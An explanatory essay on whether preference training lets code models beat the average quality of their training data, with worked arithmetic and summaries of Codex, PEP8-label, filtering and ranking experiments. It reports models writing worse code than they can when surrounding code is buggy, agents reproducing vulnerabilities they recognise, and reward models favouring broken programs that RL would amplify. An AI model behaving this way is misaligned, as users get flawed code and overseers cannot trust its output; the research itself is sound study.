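# Whether human-feedback training lets models tell good code from bad, beyond the commonest patterns in their training data

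## The argument, and how preference training differs from imitation

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, such as the opening of a sentence or a program, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). To generate text, software around the network picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a very large corpus of text and code, much of it from the internet. The result is called a base model. Later stages of training change how the model behaves. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more outputs like the ones they chose.

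Many programmers doubt that a model made this way can write good code. Public repositories hold homework, abandoned prototypes and snippets from tutorials ten years out of date, and a model that learns to predict such code will presumably write code of the same average quality. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that learned from open-source code, and hypothesized that it most often reproduces the bugs that are most visible in public repositories. In password storage, for example, programmers once considered the MD5 hash function secure, old code still uses insecure hashes, and Copilot kept suggesting them. This remained a hypothesis because Pearce knew of no study of the security of GitHub's code as a whole.

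The usual reply is that a model can learn what programmers commonly write without having to write that way itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a coding assistant, which should be able to recognise common programming mistakes in order to correct them. When it generates code, however, its developers want to bias it towards the high-quality code in its training data, which may be rare. Similarly, they argue that a model should be able to recognise a misconception held by half of all people without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject. RLHF looks like a way to get that bias, because the people giving feedback judge which of two outputs is better, regardless of how common each is on GitHub. The same idea shapes current work on code models, such as Sivapiran and Uddin's *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained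 or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), which describes alignment as training on preference data so that outputs "better meet established quality standards".

The reply is right about something, but how much it gets you depends on the arithmetic of the two kinds of training.

### Imitation

Next-token training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in the corpus. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, and training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as it can. Suppose that in some recurring situation the corpus has form A 80% of the time and form B 20%. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss is

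−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

and this is smallest at p = 0.8. The ideal imitator copies the frequencies. Improving on the corpus counts as an error: if B is the better form, a model that wrote it 93% of the time would have more than four times the minimum loss.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for language models, criticizes the imitation objective on two grounds. It pushes a model to put probability on every human example, including the low-quality ones, and it doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. Both criticisms also apply to code. For example, the objective treats `<` where the program needs `<=` as one wrong token, and it treats an unexpected but harmless variable name as one wrong token too.

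Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of examples that the developer has selected or commissioned. It is still imitation, though of better material, and it already answers part of the objection without comparisons, because a model that copies the frequencies of a set containing only good examples will write good code. But Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that teaching quality by imitation requires either training only on the very best data, which limits the size of the set, or training the model to imitate many examples of lower quality. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because a reviewer can see that one function is clearer than another without being able to write the better one quickly, or perhaps at all.

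### Reward models and the KL penalty

RLHF typically begins with a fine-tuned model. The developer samples pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred outputs higher scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

A rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

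P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the gap is 0, people split evenly; if it is 1, 73% choose the higher-scoring output, and if it is 2, 88% do. Training fits the scores to people's choices by minimising log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)) over all the pairs, where r_good is the score of the output the person picked and r_bad is the score of the other.

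The core of the reply is that this rule does not include how often A or B appears in the corpus. Corpus frequency does affect which pairs are compared, however, because the pairs are usually sampled from the model itself. If the model writes one form 20% of the time and the alternative 80% of the time, about a third of pairs will contain both. If it writes a form only once in a million samples, raters will in practice never see it.

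The rule also assumes that a single score can represent people's preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways in which this fails: preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one number. The last problem is serious for code. One reviewer may prefer a piece of code because its functions are short and another because it is harder to attack, but the reward model combines both reasons into one score.

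In the final step the model generates outputs, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives output y on prompt x, and π_base(y|x) for the starting model's probability. (In practice the starting model is usually the fine-tuned one; the example below starts from a base model to keep the numbers plain.) The quantity to maximise, averaged over outputs, is

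r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model learned its scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

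This problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, and maximise the penalised reward subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives log π(y|x) = log π_base(y|x) + r(x,y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The ideal result of RLHF is the starting model's distribution, with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to get direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same optimum but trains a model on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

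The constant cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so the odds after training equal the odds before training times exp(gap/β).

### A database query, worked through

A program that looks up a user by email address can build the database command by joining strings, which means pasting whatever the user typed into the command's text. This works for ordinary addresses, but an attacker can type SQL code instead of an address and have the database run it, which is called SQL injection. A parameterised query sends the command and the typed value separately, so the database never treats the value as a command. Suppose the base model joins strings 80% of the time and writes a parameterised query the other 20%.

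Even without any human judgement, sampling at a low "temperature", as many tools do, makes common patterns more frequent, whether they are good or bad. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared, so 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, and the joined string's share of the output rises from 80% to 94%.

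The common pattern is often good. If 40% of a model's attempts at a problem are right and the other 60% divide evenly among six different bugs, squaring the probabilities raises the right answer's share to 73%, because each bug is less common than the correct solution. Rarity doesn't indicate quality either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. The objection is strongest where programmers share a bad habit, as with the joined string.

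If raters choose the parameterised query 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2. At β = 1, this multiplies the odds of the safer form by e², or about 7.4, raising them from 1:4 to 1.85:1, a probability of 65%. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises to 93%. The table shows other cases.

| Raters who choose the parameterised query | Reward gap | β | Share of parameterised queries after training |
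|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 88% | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| 88% | 2 | 0.5 | 93% |
| 50% | 0 | any | 20% |
| 27% | −1 | 1 | 8% |

A reward can make the less likely of two forms the more likely one, which sharpening cannot do. But a bare majority of raters may not be enough. At β = 1, the raters' odds multiply the base model's odds, so the safer form becomes the more likely one only if more than 80% of raters choose it. If 70% chose it, the trained model would still join strings 63% of the time. At β = 0.5, the threshold drops to two thirds.

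The table's last row is a problem for the reply. If raters pick the familiar form 73% of the time, perhaps because it is shorter and they have seen it so often, the safer form falls from 20% to about 8%, and human-feedback training makes the model worse. This is a real possibility, since annotators systematically favour familiar text, according to *Verbalized Sampling*. If raters rewarded only familiarity, so that each output's reward was its log-probability under the base model, training at β = 1 would give exactly the same distribution as sampling the base model at temperature 0.5. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, concludes from the same formula that training shifts probability towards the worse of two outputs when the reward ranks them in the wrong order. In a post reproduced by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the RLHF reward as a proxy for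 "what looks good to humans", as distinct from solving the problem correctly.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that when two outputs earn the same reward, training preserves their relative odds from the base model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the base model writes one safe form of the query nineteen times as often as another. If raters like both equally, training makes both more common but keeps the ratio at nineteen to one. Among forms that raters like equally, the model therefore still favors those that were more frequent in the corpus.

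Code that the base model hardly ever writes can stay rare even when the reward model strongly prefers it. Suppose a form has a probability of one in a million, a reward gap of 2 over everything else, and β = 0.5. The multiplier is again about 55, which raises the form's probability to roughly 1 in 18,000, so a user would almost never see it. Cutting β to about 0.145 would in theory make the form half of all outputs, but the formula describes an ideal optimum that real training may not reach. A model that samples the form once in a million attempts will almost never be rewarded for it during training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards only mark outputs valid or invalid and β is very small, a network that cannot represent the ideal distribution will tend to collapse onto a narrow set of valid outputs. A small β also lets the model produce outputs unlike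 any the reward model has seen, where its scores mean little.

The example is simplified, with only two forms, one prompt and a reward model that has learned the raters' choices perfectly. But it shows that the reply needs evidence that raters prefer the better code and that the base model already writes that code often enough for preference training to reinforce it.

### Why "average" is the wrong word for a base model

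The objection also has a weakness unrelated to RLHF. A base model that has seen both queries built by joining strings and parameterised queries will write one or the other, with probabilities that depend on the prompt, because two programs can't be averaged. The 80% and 20% above apply to one prompt, and would be different if the code around the cursor were different.

Pearce measured how much Copilot's suggestions varied with the prompt. He asked Copilot to complete a Python function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database, then repeated the request, changing one thing in the prompt at a time and leaving the model unchanged. With the original file, 6 of 25 valid suggestions were open to SQL injection. When the file already contained another database function, 0 of 18 were vulnerable if that function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were if it was not.

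Other edits had smaller and odder effects. When the file named the lead author of a very popular Python library as its author, 4 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable, and when it named Pearce, 11 of 24 were. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to the comment produced 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, more than the 6 produced without them. With samples this small, the gaps between 4, 6 and 10 could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that the author's name matters. The difference between 0 of 18 and 17 of 18 is far too large to be chance. These figures are for the 2021 version of Copilot. A replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), found that a later version no longer produced the vulnerability in one of the original scenarios, where a web page displays user-supplied text.

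A base model is therefore better described as continuing the file in front of it, at roughly the quality already there. This helps a careful programmer with a clean codebase, but bad surrounding code can make nearly every suggestion bad, which is worse than the word "average" suggests. How rare a form is also depends on the prompt. A form that the model almost never writes in an empty file may be its most likely output in a file that already uses it, which would give preference training many more samples of that form to learn from.

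### What counts as better code

Code quality here means four properties, which researchers measure separately. Correctness is whether the program does what the task requires, which researchers usually check with automatic tests. Security is the absence of weaknesses that an attacker could use; Pearce checked for them with CodeQL, an automatic code analyser, and by hand where CodeQL could not. Efficiency is how much time and memory the program needs. Maintainability, which includes readability, is how easily another programmer can understand and change the program. A single score is not enough, because the joined string passes any test that uses ordinary addresses, runs quickly and, some would say, is the easier version to read, yet it is insecure. Askell and colleagues remark that code either passes tests or fails them, while code quality "seems like a continuum". In their experiment, preference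 training did little better than imitation at picking out code that passed.

A common measure in this literature, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If each sample passes independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 20% of the time on a single try has a pass@10 of 89%. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that pass. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain a pass, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A high pass@k means that the samples probably include a good program, but someone still has to identify it.

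Best-of-n tries to find them by sampling n outputs and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest, without training the model further. In the query example, a scorer that always ranked the parameterised query first would select it 89% of the time from ten samples. A scorer that always ranked it last would select it only if all ten samples were parameterised, which would happen about once in ten million attempts.

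All this leaves three separate claims inside the statement that RLHF teaches a model good code from bad:

- *Ranking*: the model, or a reward model made from it, scores good code above bad.
- *Writing*: the model produces the good code by default, on an ordinary request.
- *Exceeding*: the model's code is better than the average of its corpus.

People easily confuse ranking, writing and exceeding, but one can hold when another fails. In the table's top row, with β = 2, the reward model ranks the two queries correctly, but the trained model still writes the worse one 60% of the time, so ranking holds and writing fails. Exceeding also holds, because the model parameterises 40% of its queries, twice the rate in the corpus. If 95% of the queries in a specialised corpus are parameterised, a model that parameterises 90% of its own writes good code by default but does worse than its sources.

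Outside programming, there has been decent evidence since 2020 that models trained on human feedback can exceed human-written examples. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. People preferred the output of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the output of a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. The raters were judging what the training had rewarded, which was whether people like the summary. Their approval would be weaker evidence for a program, because a program also has to run correctly on inputs that the rater never tried.

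## Codex: a model that matches the quality of the code around it

Pearce varied the code around the cursor for a single function. OpenAI ran a larger test of the same kind on Codex, the model family that Copilot's model descended from. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex by training GPT language models further on public Python code from GitHub. Codex had no preference training, so its behaviour shows the effect of imitation alone.

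The test used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Such code compiles and often runs without errors, but gives a wrong answer. Codex then attempted 158 problems. Some prompts began with three other problems and their solutions, either all correct or all buggy, and others had no examples. In a further variant, Chen and colleagues added a comment asking for correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

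Codex solved fewer problems after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. Chen and colleagues plotted the gap but gave no number for it. The gap grew with model size, and the comment asking for correct code helped only a little. Codex also wrote significantly worse code with no examples in the prompt than with correct ones.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" concludes that Codex can write better code than it does, and calls this misalignment rather than incompetence. By the paper's definition, a model is misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A. The experiment measured the first capability, since the same model wrote fewer bugs after good examples. For the second, the paper only assumes that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the comment asking for correct code.

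Chen and colleagues thought the buggy examples were unlikely to have lowered the model's scores much just by being unusual input, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. The gap also grows with model size, which suggests another cause, although part of that growth may occur simply because small models solve few problems and so have few to lose.

### Why imitation tracks quality

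The result follows from the next-token objective. Suppose that half of all files come from careful programmers, who put a certain kind of bug in 5% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who put it in 40%. A model that has seen nothing of the file should give the bug a probability of 22.5%, the average of the two. If the file already contains three functions with the bug, the probability that its author is careless is

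0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.05³) = 99.8%

and the best prediction for the next function is a bug 40% of the time. The other cases work the same way.

| What the model has to go on | Probability that the author is careless | Probability of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| Three buggy functions | 99.8% | 40% |
| Nothing | 50% | 22.5% |
| Three correct functions | 20% | 12% |
| A reliable label saying "careful" | 0% | 5% |

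Codex was trained without any reward for good code. It distinguishes buggy functions from correct ones because doing so lowers its prediction error, and it uses the distinction to match the file. A model that couldn't distinguish them would write the bug 22.5% of the time regardless of the preceding code. The drop in Codex's results is therefore evidence that imitation alone teaches something close to the ability described in the ranking claim, even though Codex fails to write good code whenever the surrounding code is bad.

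The network ranks code only implicitly, through its predictions, so no one can read off a score. The ranking also covers only flaws that tend to occur together. If careful and careless programmers join SQL strings equally often, a joined string doesn't help predict the rest of the file, so training on prediction doesn't push the network to group joined strings with other signs of bad code.

### Prompts, labels and filters

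The table's last two rows suggest how to get better code out of an imitator without preference training. The easiest way is to put good code in the prompt. Chen and colleagues showed that this works for Codex, but later results are mixed. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which adding a function signature or a few worked examples improved correctness most clearly, while other prompting techniques had no statistically significant effect. The choice of examples matters. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), the best pass@1 on Java problems without examples was 42.17%. The pass rate was well below that when every prompt included the same three examples, and choosing examples by their similarity to the problem recovered most of the loss.

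Chen and colleagues suggested labelling the training data by code quality and then prompting the model with the high-quality label, which would specify the desired quality more directly than three examples do. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with PEP8, the official style guide for Python, which covers matters such as spacing, naming and line length. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.5 million Python files. They scored each line with the style checker pycodestyle, as minus the number of violations per character. Before each line they inserted a special token marking it as good or bad, and a line counted as good only if it had no violations.

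The model learned to predict the text and the markers together. To generate code, Korbak and colleagues started it with the good marker and set the probability of the bad marker to zero. The model could still put good markers before later lines, and they deleted those markers from the output. Despite the paper's title, no person judged any code for this task. The model still learned by imitation, but from a corpus in which markers identified the lines worth imitating.

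The labelled model's code had fewer style violations than that of a model trained normally on the same amount of data. Korbak and colleagues show the PEP8 scores only in a plot, but they give figures for a parallel task on offensive text, where the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

They also tried discarding every file whose average score fell below a threshold and training repeatedly on the rest. This filtering reduced PEP8 violations even further than the labels did. Its effect on the model's ability depends on the measure. The filtered model's predictions were further from those of a much larger Codex model, and Korbak and colleagues used this distance as a rough indicator of general capability. But on HumanEval, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training at pass@100. The labelled model fell short, so labels improved style but made the model somewhat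 worse at writing working programs, at least in a model this small.

Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the labels late in training, when preference training normally happens. They trained models in the ordinary way for 50% or 90% of the data and introduced the labels only afterwards. These models never reached the scores of the one that had labels from the start, although the difference was clearest on the tasks that did not involve code. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at this late stage, but left it out of the paper because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The omitted experiment is weak evidence against RLHF, but it does show that RLHF isn't automatically better than using labels.

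The best-measured example of filtering is more recent and uses a larger model. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues collected 4.4 million Python functions and checked them with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns. It flagged 4.98% of the functions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the full set and had it write 551,000 functions, of which Semgrep flagged 5.85%. When they repeated the experiment without the flagged functions and those with syntax errors, about 6% of the data in all, Semgrep flagged 2.16% of the output.

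By this measure, the model trained on everything did slightly worse than its fine-tuning data, and removing a small part of that data cut the share of flagged output by almost two thirds. The 2.16% still flagged may come from the two trillion tokens of DeepSeek-Coder's earlier training, which were not filtered. Improta and colleagues report similar functional correctness for the two models, but part of their assessment was whether the output exactly matched the original function, which is a crude test. And since Semgrep both filtered the training data and checked the output, the experiment can't show whether flaws that Semgrep misses became any rarer. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 16 concern maintainability.

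The wider literature supports training data as a partial explanation for the quality of generated code. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and Cai (2026) reviewed 114 papers connecting faults in training data to faults in generated code. They treat data curation as one of several layers of quality control and call for more controlled research on which data faults cause which code faults.

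### Whether current models still continue bad code

The Codex and PEP8 experiments are now dated. Today's coding models have usually been fine-tuned on instructions, trained on preferences and trained with rewards for code that passes tests. Many work as agents that read files, edit them and run commands over many steps.

Models trained with human feedback still continue bad code in some settings. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes the closest current equivalent of the Codex test. In 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web backend in a repository that already held other applications. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was 3.4% lower on average. In 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, where agents completed code critical to memory safety, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. The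 effect may be larger there because the agents were completing an existing program rather than writing a separate one, but 20 pairs is a small sample.

When the researchers asked the agents to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the repository. In 69.9% of cases, they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, and asking about a piece of code can itself prompt the model to examine it more closely. Even so, the agents could often identify a flaw they had just written, which matches the gap between ranking code and writing it that Chen and colleagues inferred for Codex.

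One example in *Pattern over Pixels* (Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo, 2026) shows how a model can come to match the code around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a screenshot of a web page and its HTML code, with one box's width left blank and every other box's width set to 100%. The model detected that the box in the screenshot was wider than its container and calculated that its width should be about 120%. It then discarded the calculation to "match the others".

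Other evidence suggests that messy surrounding code sometimes does little harm. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in how clean the code was. Over 660 trials, Claude Code passed the tests equally often in both, although in the clean versions it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools for code quality, so the null result on pass rates goes against his employer's commercial interest. But untidy code that works is a weaker test than buggy code, and passing tests doesn't show whether the code the agent added was tidy.

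*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task outside programming, looking up numbers and keeping a running total. The models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context, and asking them to check themselves did not fully solve this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reported that the effect did not depend on model size and disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. If that carried over to code, reasoning would fix a problem that was worse in larger Codex models, but the results on coding agents suggest that it carries over only in part.

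Models can also repeat bugs that are not in the prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects and gave models the code up to the line before each bug. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. Of the bugs that GPT-4o wrote, 82.61% were identical to the historical ones. GPT-4o may have memorised the old versions of these public projects, or it may be easy to make the same mistake there that a human programmer first made. Either way, this problem is different from matching the quality of the prompt, and cleaning up the surrounding file would not solve it.

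None of these experiments compares one model before and after preference training, so they don't show what that stage contributed. But the formula for the ideal result of RLHF suggests that some dependence on context would remain. If the correct function has the same reward advantage in every file, training multiplies the odds of a bug by the same factor everywhere. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 1, the bug rate after three buggy functions falls from 40% to about 8%, and the rate after three correct ones falls from 12% to about 2%, so the model still writes bugs several times as often after buggy code.

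### What preference training has to beat

The usual comparison is between a preference-trained model and its base model, which has a bug rate of 22.5% in the worked example. If raters choose the correct function 88% of the time, preference training at β = 1 lowers the rate to about 4%, slightly better than the 5% from a reliable label alone. Raters would have to be right about 85% of the time to match the label. If the bug is subtle and they are right only 60% of the time, the rate falls to 16%, and putting three correct functions in the prompt would have worked better.

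Preference training may still have something to add. A label or a filter can at best bring the model to the level of the good part of the corpus, but a reward can take it further. Starting from the 5% bug rate reached with the label, raters who are right 88% of the time would bring the rate below 1%. Labels and filters also need some way to recognise quality. Style checkers and Semgrep can do this automatically for the patterns in their rules, but for readability people's judgement may be the only source, and a developer could use it to label or filter the corpus as well as to train a reward model. Preference training should therefore be compared with the same model using a good prompt, a quality label or a filtered corpus, because a style checker could have produced the same gain over raw imitation.

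## An experiment comparing imitation and preference models on code correctness

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained one model to imitate working code and another on pairs of working and broken code, then compared how well each could pick a working program out of many. This is the most direct early test of the ranking claim. But automatic tests decided which program in each pair was better, so the experiment tests the training method, not human judgement.

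### Two ways to rank a hundred programs

The researchers first trained language models on 400 billion tokens of text, a tenth of it Python, then turned them into code models by training them on another 100 billion tokens of Python alone. For the experiment, they collected about 500,000 Python functions from public GitHub repositories, and kept a function only if its repository's tests ran at least half of its lines.

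The researchers removed the body of each function and kept its opening line and its docstring, the short description programmers put at the top. Each code model with up to 13 billion parameters then wrote eight new versions, and the researchers ran the tests on all of them. Every training pair consisted of one version that passed and one that failed, both written by a model. If the passing version had been the human original, the preference model could have learned to recognise human authorship instead of correctness.

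The researchers trained the imitation model only on the passing versions, with the usual next-token loss. They then ranked programs by the average log-probability the model gave to each program's tokens. Averaging keeps the ranking from favoring programs just because they are short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a program of 20 tokens has a total probability of about 12%, and one of 100 tokens has about 0.003%.

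The preference model trained on both members of each pair and gave each program a single score. Its loss was log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), the same as for a reward model in RLHF. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the passing program scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Askell and colleagues admit that this isn't the natural loss for pass/fail data, where a model could predict whether each program is correct. They used it so that they could compare code with tasks that have no right answer.

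For the test, a code model wrote 100 versions of each function in a held-out set, and both methods ranked them. The generator and the ranker were always the same size. The researchers then calculated how often the top-ranked version in a random group of k would pass. Number the N programs from best-ranked to worst, and let a_i be 1 if program i passes and 0 if it fails. The estimate is

Σ a_i · C(N−i, k−1) / C(N, k)

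where the fraction is the chance that a random group contains program i and nothing ranked above it. Suppose only one of the 100 programs passes and k is 10. A method that ranks it first scores 10%, which is the chance that it is in the group at all. Ranking it second gives 9.1%, and ranking it fiftieth gives about 0.01%.

The preference model did little better than the imitation model. Askell and colleagues plot the results as curves but don't give the numbers in the text. Their summary of all tasks omits the 52-billion-parameter code model because generating its samples would have taken too much compute. Despite their similar accuracy, the two methods may have chosen different programs and failed on different functions.

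Imitation already teaches models some ability to rank code, as the Codex experiment suggested, so the tie is less discouraging than it sounds. In *The Larger the Better?* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model did better when it ranked its own samples by average log-probability than when it always wrote the most likely next token.

### Why ranked tasks came out differently

The preference model did much better than the imitation model on other tasks. Askell and colleagues divided their tasks into binary ones, where an answer is either right or wrong, and ranked ones, where answers lie on a scale.

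| Task | What the model had to tell apart | Group | Preference model compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Passing and failing functions | Binary | Similar |
| Lambada | Right and wrong last words of a passage | Binary | Similar |
| Four ethics tests | Right and wrong labels, such as "acceptable" | Binary | Similar |
| Learn to Summarize | Better and worse summaries | Ranked | Much better |
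| HellaSwag | More and less sensible continuations of an event | Ranked | Much better |
| Utilitarianism | More and less pleasant situations | Ranked | Much better |

On the ranked tasks, the advantage also often grew with model size. The researchers give two reasons for the pattern. One is that the imitation baseline for code was unusually strong because the models had already trained on so much similar Python. The other is that imitation can learn a scale of quality only by discarding most of the examples or copying many mediocre ones.

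To see how the problem with scales arises, suppose a model writes a function clearly 10% of the time, passably 60% of the time and badly 30% of the time. Draw two versions at random, ignore ties, and keep the better one. The clear version wins 18% of all draws and the passable version wins 36%, mostly because passable versions are so common. An imitator trained on the winners would write the passable version twice as often as the clear one, so its probabilities would rank them in the wrong order. A preference model trained on the same pairs would rank them correctly, since the clear version wins whenever the two are compared. Training the imitator only on clear versions would also work, but it would use just a tenth of the samples.

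Pass/fail labels have only two levels, so every winner is a working program, and imitating the winners doesn't teach the model to write anything worse than the best available. The imitator still gives common solutions higher probabilities than rare ones, but this causes a mistake only when a wrong program is more familiar to the model than a correct one.

The argument is sound, but the tasks support it less than they appear to in the table. In the four ethics tests, the model chooses between two labels. Training it to give the right label more probability automatically lowers the probability of the wrong one, so examples of wrong labels add almost nothing, and imitation and preference models should be expected to tie. Only code and Lambada are informative binary tasks. The researchers report that the imitation baseline was strong on both, so the results can't separate the effect of a strong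 baseline from the effect of binary labels.

Two of the ranked tasks also have problems. All of HellaSwag's wrong continuations came from models, so a preference model could gain accuracy by learning to spot machine-written text, a shortcut the code experiment was designed to block. In Utilitarianism, the imitation method had to judge how pleasant a situation was by how probable its description was, and there is little reason for the two to match. The summaries, which came from the project by Stiennon and colleagues, are the best evidence. Askell and colleagues had 64,000 human-ranked pairs for training and 29,000 for testing.

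### When more samples lead to a worse choice

In some of the curves from the code experiment, choosing from more samples gave a worse result over part of the range. Askell and colleagues call this a robustness failure of preference modelling. A good ranker should benefit from more samples, because a larger group is more likely to contain a correct program. But the preference model gave some broken programs very high scores, and a larger group is also more likely to contain one of those.

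A small number of such programs is enough. Suppose that 30% of a model's samples are correct, 69% are broken in ways that the reward model recognises, and 1% are broken but score higher than any correct program. The top choice among k samples is correct if the group contains at least one correct program and none of the deceptive ones, which has a probability of

0.99^k − 0.69^k

This is 30% for a single sample, peaks at 88% with ten samples, and falls to 37% with 100. The reward model is the same throughout, and it still ranks the great majority of pairs correctly. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave under a hard search for its highest scores.

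Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind. In the same example, suppose the deceptive programs score 2 points higher than the correct ones, and that before training the model writes one deceptive program for every 30 correct ones. At β = 0.5, the formula for the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the odds of a deceptive program by 55, so the trained model writes almost two deceptive programs for every correct one. Askell and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on code, but they expected a model trained that way to produce good results about as well as its reward model could recognise them. Their experiment directly tests how well models rank code, and it is evidence about how well they write code only if that expectation is right.

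### Maths verifiers and later judges of code

A similar experiment on mathematics, published shortly before, had a much more favourable result. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school-level problems with written solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, the verifier picked one solution out of 100. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

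These labels were binary, so the distinction between binary and ranked tasks can't explain why the verifier helped. Askell and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the baseline, since the maths models had only thousands of problems to imitate, whereas their own code models had trained on millions of Python files. A shortage of data is plausible as part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers gave no benefit when the training set was small and helped only as it grew.

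The two experiments also made different comparisons. In the maths experiment, the fine-tuned model gave a single answer at temperature 0, while the verifier chose from 100 solutions. In the code experiment, both methods ranked the same 100 programs. Some of the verifier's apparent advantage in maths may therefore come from having many solutions to choose from, which could also have helped a ranking by log-probability.

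The verifiers had the same weakness as the code rankers. Their accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, as the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifiers ranked highly. Cobbe and colleagues reduced this risk by taking a vote among the final answers of the highest-ranked solutions. With 100 samples, using the top three to five solutions worked best. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, and suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

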